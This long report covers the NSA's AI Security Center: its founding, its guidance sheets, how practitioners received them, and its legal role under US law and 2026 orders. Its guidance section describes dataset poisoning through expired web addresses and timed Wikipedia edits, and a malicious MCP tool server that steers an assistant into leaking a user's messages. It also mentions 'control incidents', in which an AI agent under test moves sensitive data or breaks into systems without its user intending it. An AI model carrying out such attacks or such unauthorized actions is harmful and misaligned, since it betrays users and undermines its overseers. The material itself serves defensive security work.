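# The NSA AI Security Center: Reception, Criticism and Influence

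## What the center is and what it has published since 2023

The AI Security Center is a unit of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that spies on foreign electronic communications. Its job is to protect the AI systems that American national security depends on. Gen. Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the center on 28 September 2023. It has officially been called the Super Intelligence Security Center since autumn 2026. Its public output is written security advice. The center led the writing of some of it, but other agencies led most of it, with the NSA as a co-signer.

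The NSA, founded in 1952, has two missions. One is signals intelligence, which means intercepting communications and breaking into foreign networks. The other is cybersecurity, which the NSA (2026) describes as preventing and eradicating threats to national security systems. These are the federal information systems used for intelligence, cryptology, military command or weapons. The agency gives particular attention to the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the US military. The center is part of the cybersecurity mission, although Nakasone wanted it to draw on foreign intelligence as well.

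### Founding, tasks and name

Nakasone made the announcement at the National Press Club in Washington. He led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, and each had recently finished a review of how it would use AI. Matishak reports in *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says* that one finding was a "clear need" to focus on AI security. Nakasone thought the work fell to the NSA because the agency is the federal manager for national security systems and already had close ties to military suppliers. He expected foreign adversaries, who were building their own AI, to start exploiting weaknesses in American and allied systems. He also warned that adversaries with a long record of stealing American intellectual property would try to take over the country's advances in AI and "corrupt our application of it" (Clark, 2023, *AI Security Center to open at National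 Security Agency*).

The center partly consolidated AI security work that the NSA already had under way. Nakasone placed it in the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the NSA's office for work with private companies, and named industry, national laboratories, universities, other intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and selected foreign partners as its collaborators. He also promised that the center would be the focal point for best practices, evaluation methodology (ways to test whether an AI system is secure) and risk frameworks (schemes for sorting and ranking what can go wrong).

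The following spring, the NSA (2024) listed the center's tasks as detecting and countering AI vulnerabilities, building partnerships, promoting best practices and keeping the agency ahead of adversaries' techniques. The list no longer included evaluation methods and risk frameworks, though in the same release the NSA promised guidance on "model testing and red teaming" (having friendly attackers try to break a system).

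Nakasone's definition of AI security is short: protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". The center's later documents supply a plain case of each:

- Learning: an attacker buys a lapsed web address to which an image collection still points, and replaces the pictures. The next model that trains on the collection learns from the fakes.
- Doing: an AI assistant looks up a software tool by name and runs an attacker's program that has the same name.
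- Revealing: an outsider studies a model's answers closely enough to reconstruct private records from its training data.

Theft doesn't fit neatly under these three verbs, since a stolen model may work exactly as its builders intended. Nakasone added protection from theft and ordinary digital attacks separately, and the center's first publication discusses theft at length.

The change of name came from the White House. On 22 September 2026 President Trump announced that official documents would call AI "super intelligence", Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. A week later he signed the executive order that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of a new era. The order also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the term, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.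 The center's new name was in use well before that deadline. The menu on an NSA (2026) press page from the end of September still had the old name, but a release of 20 October had the new one.

The new name is easy to misread. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and that some agencies still write "AI". The center works on much more ordinary systems. Its 2025 guidance adopted the definition of AI in federal law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set.

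### The guidance documents

Most of the public documents are Cybersecurity Information Sheets, the NSA's format for non-binding advice. *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, the first one on AI after the announcement, was not the center's work. The NSA joined Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others in publishing it in November 2023 for the people who build, supply and own AI systems. CISA, which protects civilian federal networks and advises critical infrastructure, appears in nearly all of what follows.

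NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the center's own first sheet, came out on 15 April 2024. It is meant for owners of national security systems and defense companies that run externally built AI on their own premises or in a private cloud. The agencies expressly exclude organizations that only use AI deployed by others, such as a firm that subscribes to a hosted chatbot. The main threats are theft of data or of the model itself, and hostile takeover of a running system. The agencies give the most protective advice for a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. They recommend keeping the weights in an isolated vault or a dedicated hardware device and requiring two people to authorize privileged access. They also advise buyers to demand a threat model from the developer (an account of who might attack the system and how), and to inspect an imported model in a closed-off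 environment before moving it to the main network. Much of the remaining advice, such as multifactor login, patching and logging, would suit any server, as the agencies acknowledge when they write that "AI systems are software systems".

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) followed thirteen months later, again under the center's lead. Its readership is wider, including civilian federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure as well as the military and its suppliers. It is also the more specific of the two, covering three risks: a tainted data supply chain, deliberately "poisoned" data, and drift, in which real-world inputs gradually diverge from a model's training data.

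One way to poison a dataset is to buy expired web addresses. Large image collections are often just lists of addresses, so anyone who buys enough of the expired ones controls part of the collection. This costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. A second method relies on Wikipedia publishing snapshots of itself at known times. An attacker who edits pages just before a snapshot can get the changes into the published copy before volunteers undo them. The sheet's estimate is that up to 6.5% of the encyclopedia could be poisoned this way. The agencies advise curators to counter the first method by publishing a cryptographic hash of each item, a short code that changes if the item changes, and advise users to discard any item that fails the check. They suggest countering the second by taking snapshots in random order or freezing edits long enough for review. They also recommend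 digital signatures on every revision of a dataset.

Some of this advice is weaker than the rest. The agencies propose telling drift from an attack by how fast the change happens, on the grounds that slow change is probably drift and abrupt change is probably an intruder. A patient attacker could defeat that rule, and the agencies concede elsewhere in the sheet that subtle edits are harder to defend against. They also admit that nobody can yet prescribe a precise method for filtering bad material out of web-scale data.

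Other agencies led the next three documents. In December 2025 the NSA joined CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and others in publishing principles for putting AI into operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines.

In March 2026 the center co-signed a revised Australian publication on AI supply chains. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) lists the NSA as one of seven foreign partners, which include agencies from Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The guidance is for organizations that develop, buy or deploy AI, and it covers weaknesses that can enter through outside training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware or third-party services. MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) highlights the new advice to quarantine and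 test AI data before full adoption. The guidance is also meant to inform the questions buyers ask vendors. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* names the NSA first even though the document is Australian, so headlines are weak evidence of which agency led a publication.

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* followed on 30 April 2026. Agentic AI plans and carries out tasks with little human supervision. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* summarizes the threats as flaws that agents inherit from the language models inside them, more points of attack, and unclear accountability. The agencies advise organizations to begin with lower-risk tasks and to build in security controls from the start. The NSA signed the guidance, but its later guidance credits the Australian centre as author.

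That later guidance, NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), is the only one of the eight documents that the NSA issued alone. The cover carries only the agency's name, but the press release of 20 May 2026 attributes the sheet to the center. MCP, which the company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common message format through which AI assistants connect to outside tools and data. The sheet is for organizations that use MCP in production or for sensitive work, and it is the most technical of the center's publications. The NSA complains that the protocol leaves security to whoever implements it. For instance, authorization is optional, and a tool that a user has approved can often change what it does without new approval.

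In one of the sheet's cases, researchers connected an assistant to a trusted WhatsApp add-on and a malicious tool server. The malicious server showed harmless instructions at installation and switched to hostile ones after its second use. It then steered the assistant into exposing the user's messages, with no notice or request for approval. The NSA recommends running each tool in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. It also recommends adding signatures and expiry times to messages, and regularly scanning an organization's own network for unauthorized MCP servers.

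The most recent document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, appeared in October 2026. In its 20 October release, the NSA (2026) announced that the center "joins" CISA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's civilian AI testing body, which also has a "Super Intelligence" name. The document covers what the agencies call control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that its user did not intend, such as moving sensitive data or breaking into a system. Earlier sheets mostly assumed an outside attacker, but these incidents can start with the AI system itself during a test. The ten practices cover preparing for, detecting, containing, recovering from and reporting such incidents. The agencies address them to security staff in the AI and cybersecurity industries and to those who protect national security systems and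 defense suppliers.

| Date | Document | Lead | Part played by the NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | UK | NSA joined |
| Apr 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | The center | Led six partner agencies |
| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | The center | Led five partner agencies |
| Dec 2025 | AI in operational technology | CISA and Australia | NSA joined |
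| Mar 2026 | AI supply chain risks | Australia | NSA joined |
| Apr 2026 | *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Australia, with CISA | NSA joined |
| May 2026 | *Model Context Protocol* | The center | Sole author |
| Oct 2026 | Incident readiness | CAISI | The center joined |

That makes three documents that the center led and five that the NSA or the center joined. The count depends somewhat on what qualifies. It excludes *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2024 Australian publication that the center's first sheet builds on, because the NSA's press listings on AI do not include it. It also excludes a June 2026 statement from the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) because it is a call to action, although the NSA lists it among its AI items. The NSA site's press tag for the center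 is also an unreliable guide. As of July 2026, it returned three items, including one about a trip to a trade conference, and omitted the MCP release.

### What the public record leaves out

Of Nakasone's three promises, only best practices has a clear public product. The center has not made any evaluation method public. The 2024 sheet recommends testing models against attack and hiring outside experts to do it, but gives no procedure, and the October 2026 practices deal with tests that go wrong. For risk frameworks, the center refers readers elsewhere, chiefly to the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. The sheets contain long lists of risks, but these are not a framework because they don't help an organization decide which risk to deal with first.

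The center may well have produced both for classified readers, but outsiders cannot check. According to the NSA's index of its guidance, some documents require a military access card, although the restricted titles listed there are not about AI. The October release contains a stray editing note, "Low Side Link". "Low side" is government slang for unclassified networks, so a version for classified networks probably exists too, though this is a guess based on those three words.

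Basic facts about the organization are missing as well. Nakasone did not say who would lead the center or how large it might grow, and the releases that accompany its guidance give no staff numbers or budget. The NSA introduced Tahira Mammen as the center's chief in a September 2024 podcast episode. The center's place in the agency is also a little uncertain. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that the future of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center was unclear, but the NSA's website still listed the AI Security Center under that office in October.

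The largest gap concerns the center's work with companies. The NSA page on the center describes its goal as defending the nation's AI through "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry and others, but none of the releases names a company that the center has helped or an attack that it stopped. The published advice also shows no visible use of intelligence. All 19 references in the 2024 sheet and all 25 in the MCP sheet are to public material, much of it from security firms, academics and other agencies, and neither sheet names a hostile state. The poisoning figures in the 2025 sheet come from outside research from 2023. Secret reporting may have guided the choice of topics, but a reader with the same public sources could have written most of what the center has published, and whatever else the center knows has gone to people who cannot discuss it.

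## How practitioners and allied governments received and used its guidance

Few outsiders have written about the center's guidance in any depth. Most of the published response is news summaries, law-firm notices and articles by vendors. Allied governments have used the guidance more visibly, but they also supplied much of the material the center started from. None of this shows that the guidance changed how any organization protects its AI systems.

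### Written reactions

Commentary is mainly about *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024), *AI Data Security* (May 2025) and the Australian-led *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (spring 2026). Searches of the web and research papers for these titles, combined with words such as "experts" and "critique", found no detailed review by an independent security researcher. Searches that added the names of Adam Shostack and Gary McGraw, who both write on software security, also found none. The searches did not cover news archives, which may hold more. The cryptographer Schneier (2023), in *NSA AI Security Center*, quoted the center's launch announcement on his widely read blog without adding an opinion.

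Press coverage of the April 2024 sheet mostly repeated the NSA's release. MeriTalk and Cooper (2024), in *NSA, Partners Release Guidance for Deploying Secure AI Systems*, carried the same quotation from Dave Luber, the NSA's cybersecurity director, who called the agency "uniquely positioned" to give such advice. PYMNTS's *NSA Warns of AI Cybersecurity Risks, Urges Businesses to Bolster Defenses* also carried it.

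Duo's *NSA Advisory Sheds Light on Securely Deploying AI Systems* quoted Metin Kortak, the chief information security officer of the security firm Rhymetec, who singled out the advice to monitor a model's behavior because "AI can be unpredictable". The article also noted that the agencies' advice to examine the data sources behind a purchased model is hard to follow, because developers seldom publish lists of them. The agencies seem to have known this, since they included the words "when available" in the recommendation.

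John Riggi of the American Hospital Association gave the May 2025 sheet its warmest praise, calling it a "crucial reference guide" and a "must-read" for health care leaders working with AI. Hospitals are well outside the center's main focus on military systems and suppliers, so his praise is some evidence that the sheet reached the wider readership it was written for.

The same sheet drew the most substantial criticism. CPO Magazine's *CISA, NSA, FBI Issue New Guidelines on AI Data Security* judged some of the advice sound in theory but impractical for large language models, because nobody can screen data on the scale of the web for malicious or inaccurate material. It considered the advice feasible for smaller, single-purpose systems. The agencies' wording is softer than this criticism suggests, since they ask for checks "as much as possible" and call filtering "a best-effort endeavor".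 But they also hold organizations responsible for keeping bad material out, and advise those that cannot do the necessary checks to avoid web-crawled data until some trust infrastructure exists. Few developers of large language models could follow that advice, so the criticism mostly stands.

Kevin Kirkwood, the chief information security officer of Exabeam, another security company, told CPO Magazine that the sheet ends with a note about the use of AI in preparing it. He wondered whether the data behind that AI had passed the checks that the sheet recommends. That's a fair question for the agencies, but Kirkwood didn't identify an error that the AI had introduced, and readers can check the advice against its public references.

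Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* praised the caution in the agencies' guidance on agents as "thoughtful, pragmatic". It also noted the agencies' admission that current methods for evaluating agents only partly capture real conditions, and took this as a sign that general guidance has limits. The article recommends filling the gap with AEGIS, Forrester's own framework of 39 controls.

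Other companies also had a commercial interest in the guidance. CyberTalk's *NSA guidance on deploying AI systems securely*, published on a security vendor's site, calls the April 2024 sheet a "landmark document". Booth, in *From Guidance to Practice*, connects the May 2025 advice to security testing by outside hackers, which her employer HackerOne sells. Law firms wrote about the guidance for their clients. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) summarizes the May 2025 sheet, while Alston & Bird's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* (2025) tells companies to audit existing AI projects and update their incident response plans. These articles show that people who sell security or legal advice found the documents useful to cite. They are poor evidence of the documents' quality, since a vendor has little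 reason to criticize guidance it uses to sell its services.

### Ordinary, general or late?

Because few reviews are available, it makes sense to check likely complaints against the documents themselves. One likely complaint, that the advice repeats ordinary cybersecurity, is largely true of the April 2024 sheet. The NSA and its partners linked its recommendations to 15 different items in CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a list of minimum protections for organizations of any kind. The links cover matters such as logins, network boundaries, logging and backups. The part on validating a model, which covers inspecting imported models, testing them after changes and preparing to return to an earlier version, has no links, and the part on protecting model weights has one.

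Victoria Pillitteri, a computer scientist at NIST, explained the thinking behind this approach at a workshop, saying that AI systems are in many ways "just smart software", so existing controls can largely carry over. OODA Loop's *NIST’s AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries* presents that as a long-standing premise of American guidance. The agencies defend the approach by saying that attackers use both standard and new techniques against AI systems. That seems right, since a thief with a stolen administrator password may not need a clever attack on the model. Still, a company with a competent security team would learn little from much of the 2024 sheet.

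The 2025 sheet is better. Its ten general practices include familiar items such as encryption, access control and secure deletion, but older security checklists have nothing quite like its long discussion of poisoned web data.

Some of the advice is specific enough to implement, and some is too general. A developer can immediately start checking a hash whenever a file downloads, or requiring two people to approve access to model weights. It is much harder to tell when an organization has complied with advice to "promote a collaborative culture" or to understand its own level of risk. Some recommendations lack a crucial number. For web-crawled data, the NSA and its partners suggest trusting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, but they don't say how many. Others depend on tools that may not exist, such as the 2024 sheet's advice that buyers use AI-specific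 scanners "if and when available".

Guidance in this field is often too general. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) objects that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and a set of British principles are mainly normative, with no mechanism for turning evidence about a system into a repeatable verdict. The paper does not direct this criticism at the center, but the 2024 sheet cites both documents and has the same gap. The agencies in effect reply that each organization should adapt the measures to its own uses and threats. This is reasonable for advice that has to suit both a weapons program and a small supplier, though the small supplier is least able to adapt it.

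The complaint about lateness is the easiest to support. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), the first systematic comparison to include the center's work, dates the spread of AI agents that use outside tools from mid-2023. The April 2024 sheet has no advice on these agents, and it mentions prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads, only in passing as a reason to clean inputs. The joint guidance on agents came two years after that sheet. The sheet on the Model Context Protocol appeared eighteen months after the protocol did, and the NSA issued it alone, so the need to agree on a text with allies cannot explain the delay. The NSA also listed topics for future guidance in its April 2024 release. The guidance on data security took thirteen months to appear, and the guidance on incident response took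 thirty.

Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents share memory, tools and tasks. They placed the NSA's guidance in the lower tier and noted that it predates the mainstream use of such systems. A project of OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogs software risks, ranked first, with 65.3%. A toolkit from the AI office of the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, scored highest on development and operation.

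I would not lean on this ranking much.

The sheets that the center had led by then covered running a bought-in model and securing its data, which are different problems from the ones tested. The comparison also came out in March 2026, just before the joint guidance on agents and the protocol sheet. Its method is still provisional. A generative AI system proposed about 1,700 candidate threats, which a certified professional then reviewed. OWASP's project had the top score, 65.3%. If that is a share of the maximum on the three-point scale, as seems likely, the project averaged 1.96, just under the 2 that the paper sets as the expected minimum, and all 16 frameworks fell short.

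### Who borrowed from whom

The center's first sheet draws heavily on allied guidance. It expands the deployment and operation sections of the British-led *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which seven of its recommendations cite directly. Its advice on login security and backups cites the Australian-led *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*. The recommendation to isolate model weights cites a 2021 Canadian document on network zones, and the one on irretrievable deletion cites British principles from 2022. The agencies also drew on OWASP's checklists and Google's Secure AI Framework.

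The NSA had co-signed the British-led text. In the agency's 2023 release, Rob Joyce, then its cybersecurity director, welcomed the chance to build security into AI from the start, which engineers had failed to do with the internet. NSA staff may have contributed some of these ideas to the earlier documents, since citations show only where an idea appeared in print. Still, the ideas appeared in print from London, Canberra and Ottawa before the center published them.

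The advice to verify files shows how the direction of borrowing later reversed. In April 2024 the center and its partners, citing the British-led guidelines, told organizations to make a hash (a short code for detecting changes) of every release of a model and store the hash in a vault. They also recommended checksums, which are similar codes, and digital signatures, which also show who vouched for a file, for every component of an AI system. For this they cited the public page of Safetensors, a file format for model weights.

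Three months later, *Comprehensive Checklist for Securely Deploying AI Systems* (Staveley, 2024) turned the sheet into a list for practitioners. It copies even the sheet's odd instruction to encrypt Safetensors files to protect their integrity. Encryption hides a file's contents, but detecting a change normally takes a hash, a signature or encryption with a built-in integrity check.

The May 2025 sheet extended the idea from models to training data, with signatures that could withstand a quantum computer. In October 2025 Australia published its own guidance on AI supply chains. It advises companies to verify data with digital signatures or checksums, according to Insurance Business' *ASD flags AI supply chain risks for Australian businesses*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) refers readers to the May 2025 sheet for more on data security.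 The NSA co-signed the revised version in March 2026.

An Australian document that the NSA later endorsed drew on the center's work. This is the clearest case of the center influencing an ally, though a modest one, because Australia co-wrote the May 2025 sheet and was partly citing itself. The British-led guidelines of 2023 have also kept their standing. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, New Zealand's copy of the March 2026 guidance, refers readers to them for wider advice on developing AI.

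Existing tools also do not fully support the recommendation. *TAIBOM* (2025), which proposes a system of verifiable declarations about datasets, reviews the existing formats for listing what a piece of software contains. It finds that SPDX can hold checksums but has no structured way to track versions of a dataset, while CycloneDX can record revisions but cannot systematically link a dataset to the model trained on it. A developer who wants the full history that the center recommends would therefore have to build part of the system. Even a complete history would not rule out poisoned data, because a valid signature proves only that nobody has altered the dataset since signing.

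### Evidence of use

Co-signature is the weakest evidence of use, because it shows only that an agency was willing to put its name to a text, not that it changed its own systems. Canada signed the April 2024 sheet but not the May 2025 one. Besides signing, Australia republished both sheets on its own website, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) labeled the first as suitable for small and medium businesses, large organizations and government. This is a much broader audience than the NSA named in its release.

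Citation is stronger evidence, because a writer has to choose one source over others. Besides the Australian reference and Staveley's checklist, an unexpected example is a guide to AI from Illinois's regulator of lawyers, which reproduced text from the NSA's April 2024 sheet. Nguyen and colleagues also treated the NSA's guidance as a framework worth comparing.

Other authors drew on other organizations' work. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) compares Cisco's scheme with work by NIST, OWASP and MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogs attacks on AI, and has no column for the NSA. The omission is not much of a criticism, because the comparison covers classifications of risk and the center has not published one. The Australian guidance also labels its risks with NIST's categories. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, still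 listed establishing AI security standards as work to be done.

Other agencies often get credit for the center's work. The NSA (2025) announced the May 2025 sheet as a release by the center, but Kirkwood called it guidance "by CISA", and Booth's article opens by naming CISA and international partners. The Australian guidance calls it "ASD's joint AI data security publication", after the Australian Signals Directorate. Counting only documents that name the center would therefore understate its reach.

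The search for citations did not cover British or European standards, NIST or Defense Department guidance, or the frameworks of OWASP and the large cloud providers, so the center's sheets may well appear in some of them.

A contractual or legal requirement would be a much firmer sign of influence. The sheets are advisory, but the agencies urge buyers to write security requirements into contracts for AI products and to consider demanding formal certification that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data. A buyer who did this would make the voluntary guidance binding on the seller. A commenter on Schneier's post, who signed as Mike D. and described a career in defense contracting, suggested another route, in which the NSA sets standards and imposes them "via other agencies". His comment is weak evidence because it is pseudonymous, and he dismissed the prospect of AI standards of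 this kind as "theater".

The May 2025 sheet relies on existing standards, such as the federal FIPS 140-3 standard for encryption modules. Where a contract already requires that standard, the supplier must meet it whether or not the center mentions it. A search of contract terms, which has not yet been done, would show whether any contract quotes the sheets themselves.

A measured change in practice would be the strongest evidence that the guidance was used. The closest available evidence is *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), an interview study with fifteen participants from industry, but it did not test the center's guidance and is too small to settle the matter. Some participants felt that security was not keeping pace with the technology. Companies could not assure clients that their AI was secure because their own vendors had given them no such assurance. Only three participants said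 that existing security measures made at least some part of their AI technically robust. The study also includes a report that customers took more interest in security while the company's model and security systems stayed the same.

Without a survey or audit of adoption, nobody can tell whether organizations followed the advice, and the number of articles about it is not evidence that they did. Companies rarely publish how they store model weights, and the most important readers, who run national security systems, may be unable to. A useful audit would compare the same organizations before and after a sheet came out, or defense suppliers with similar companies outside the sector. Publishing hashes would be among the easiest practices to count, since anyone can check whether a public dataset comes with them. Yet even a sharp rise after May 2025 would be hard to attribute to the center, because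 the researchers who described the poisoning attacks in 2023 had already explored ways to prevent them.

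## The center's place among the federal bodies responsible for AI security

The center's legal role is advisory. Congress has told it to write guidance and promote secure practices but has given it no power to inspect, license or stop anything. The government's newer powers over advanced AI belong to the NSA's director, and the order that created them does not mention the center. The center's only named role in the 2026 directives is to help AI companies protect their technology and data centers.

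### What Congress enacted

The center ran for more than a year without a law of its own. A June 2024 intelligence bill, recorded in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), would have given it one, with much broader duties than it has now. The bill mainly proposed a research test bed, a secure environment where company and university researchers could study the security of AI models at a subsidized price, including commercial models if their vendors agreed. The director could restrict what researchers published only as needed to protect classified or proprietary information. Other federal agencies could use the test bed at cost, and the center would have had to coordinate with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called.

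All of that was gone by December 2024, when Congress passed the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")* lists just three functions:

- developing guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence", meaning techniques for learning how an AI system behaves or how to manipulate it, in order to undermine it or a connected system;
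- promoting secure adoption of AI among managers of national security systems and the defense industrial base;
- anything else the director considers appropriate.

The third function is broad enough that a director could still build a test bed, but nobody has to, and researchers have lost the promise that they could publish most of what they found there. This loss matters because the test bed would have given outsiders some view of how the center examines models. The plan might have struggled anyway, because its sponsors expected the director to rely on resources from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025, less than a month after the defense act became law.

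Congress gave the center some protection. The director cannot close it until late December 2027, three years after the act became law. At least six months before closing it, the director must send the congressional intelligence committees a report explaining the reasons, including how effective the center has been. That report would be the first official assessment of the center required by law, though the committees might not make it public.

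A year later Congress added a fourth function. Section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 act, enacted on 18 December 2025, requires guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), the director must identify weaknesses that expose advanced AI to theft or sabotage, the parts of the supply chain or development process where access would most help an adversary, and strategies for detecting attacks and recovering from them. The director may work with companies and researchers who volunteer, and may supply them with computing power.

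This guidance does not seem to be public. The NSA has led or signed four AI documents since the law passed, and none is mainly about theft by foreign states. The Australian-led advice on supply chains comes closest. The law sets no deadline, and it requires the director to "publish" the guidance but allows a classified version for readers the director chooses. The center may not have written the guidance yet, or AI companies with cleared staff may already have a copy.

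### How Executive Order 14409 works

In October 2024, Biden's national security memorandum NSM-25 assigned the center classified testing of AI models' cyber abilities, a task Congress never gave it. The center would therefore have judged how dangerous a model was, as well as advising people on how to protect one. No public source shows how far the center got with this testing. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) reports that Trump replaced NSM-25 in June 2026.

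By then Trump had set up a similar kind of testing under different management. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The process has five steps:

1. Three cabinet secretaries develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well AI models can hack. They are the treasury secretary, the defense secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through CISA's director). The order gave them 60 days, until 1 August.
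2. The same officials determine the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The NSA's director makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department.
4. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
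5. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

The order's wording on the third step is ambiguous. It tells the agencies to determine the threshold and then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, so on a strict reading the director sets the threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) takes it to mean that the director decides which models meet the threshold. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, described the director's power as deciding when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Defense One's reading is the most practical, because someone must apply the threshold to particular models and the order does not name anyone else.

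Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to other trusted partners, so the public might wait much longer than a month for a model after the government first sees it. Breaking Defense (2026) instead described the 30 days as coming before the model's publication.

The order contains no penalty for a developer who stays out, and Trump added a clause saying that nothing in this part of it authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. Defense One calls this an explicit prohibition, which slightly overstates it. Officials cannot use this part of the order as the legal basis for a license, but they keep their powers under other laws. The administration has used such powers at least once. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model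 with advanced cyber abilities. This was probably the export control dispute that, according to Defense One, temporarily cut off parts of the NSA from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

The same analysts warn that a voluntary system could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Outsiders cannot easily judge these risks. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that it was unclear which models it covered. The White House did tell major developers in August that the testing would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and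 modify.

### Does the center have a part in it?

The order does not name the center. The director could assign it the testing, since the law allows any function the director considers appropriate, and the center would be an obvious choice after its assignment under NSM-25. But it is a guess that the director would choose the center, because the agency's hackers or research staff could do the work just as well.

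Official remarks have not settled the question. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in Maryland in August 2026 that "we want access to all the models". He did not name the companies in the talks or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. Defense One added that "access" could mean using a model through its maker's service, running a copy inside the government or testing it for security. Kosiba was talking about adopting AI as well as evaluating it, so his remark is weak evidence about the testing program and no evidence about the center.

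The center does appear in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which Trump signed three days after the order and which replaced NSM-25. The memorandum's main purpose is to get the most advanced models to national security staff quickly. It also directs the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director, "through the AI Security Center", to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists what this work should include, such as sharing threat intelligence, joint red-teaming and vetting personnel, and gives a 120-day deadline, which ran out on 3 October. The partnerships are voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, and the administration also wants them to support research that companies "cannot undertake alone".

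This role suits the center better than licensing would. It resembles the one Nakasone described in 2023, and a company worried about foreign spies has good reason to want the NSA's help. It also differs from the center's job under NSM-25. Joint red-teaming may involve attacking a company's model, but its purpose here is to find weaknesses the company can fix, not to decide whether the model is too dangerous to release. A classified directive could still give the center the job of making that decision.

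It is hard to tell whether the partnerships exist yet. In a joint statement of 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director described an "unprecedented level of partnership" with leading AI companies, but they credited the partnership to the administration as a whole.

On 12 June, Trump signed another memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, which set out the NSA director's role as National Manager for national security systems. MeriTalk reported that it strengthened that role and set new baseline security requirements for the systems. The center's guidance is voluntary, but if the director wrote its advice on protecting model weights into requirements for national security systems, agencies would have to follow it. There is no public sign that this has happened.

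### CAISI and CISA

CAISI was testing companies' models before Trump signed the order. Under Biden, its parent agency NIST reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too in May 2026. CAISI was to look for cybersecurity, misuse and broader national security risks. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* noted that officials were not blocking releases, though the reviews could affect how and when a model came out.

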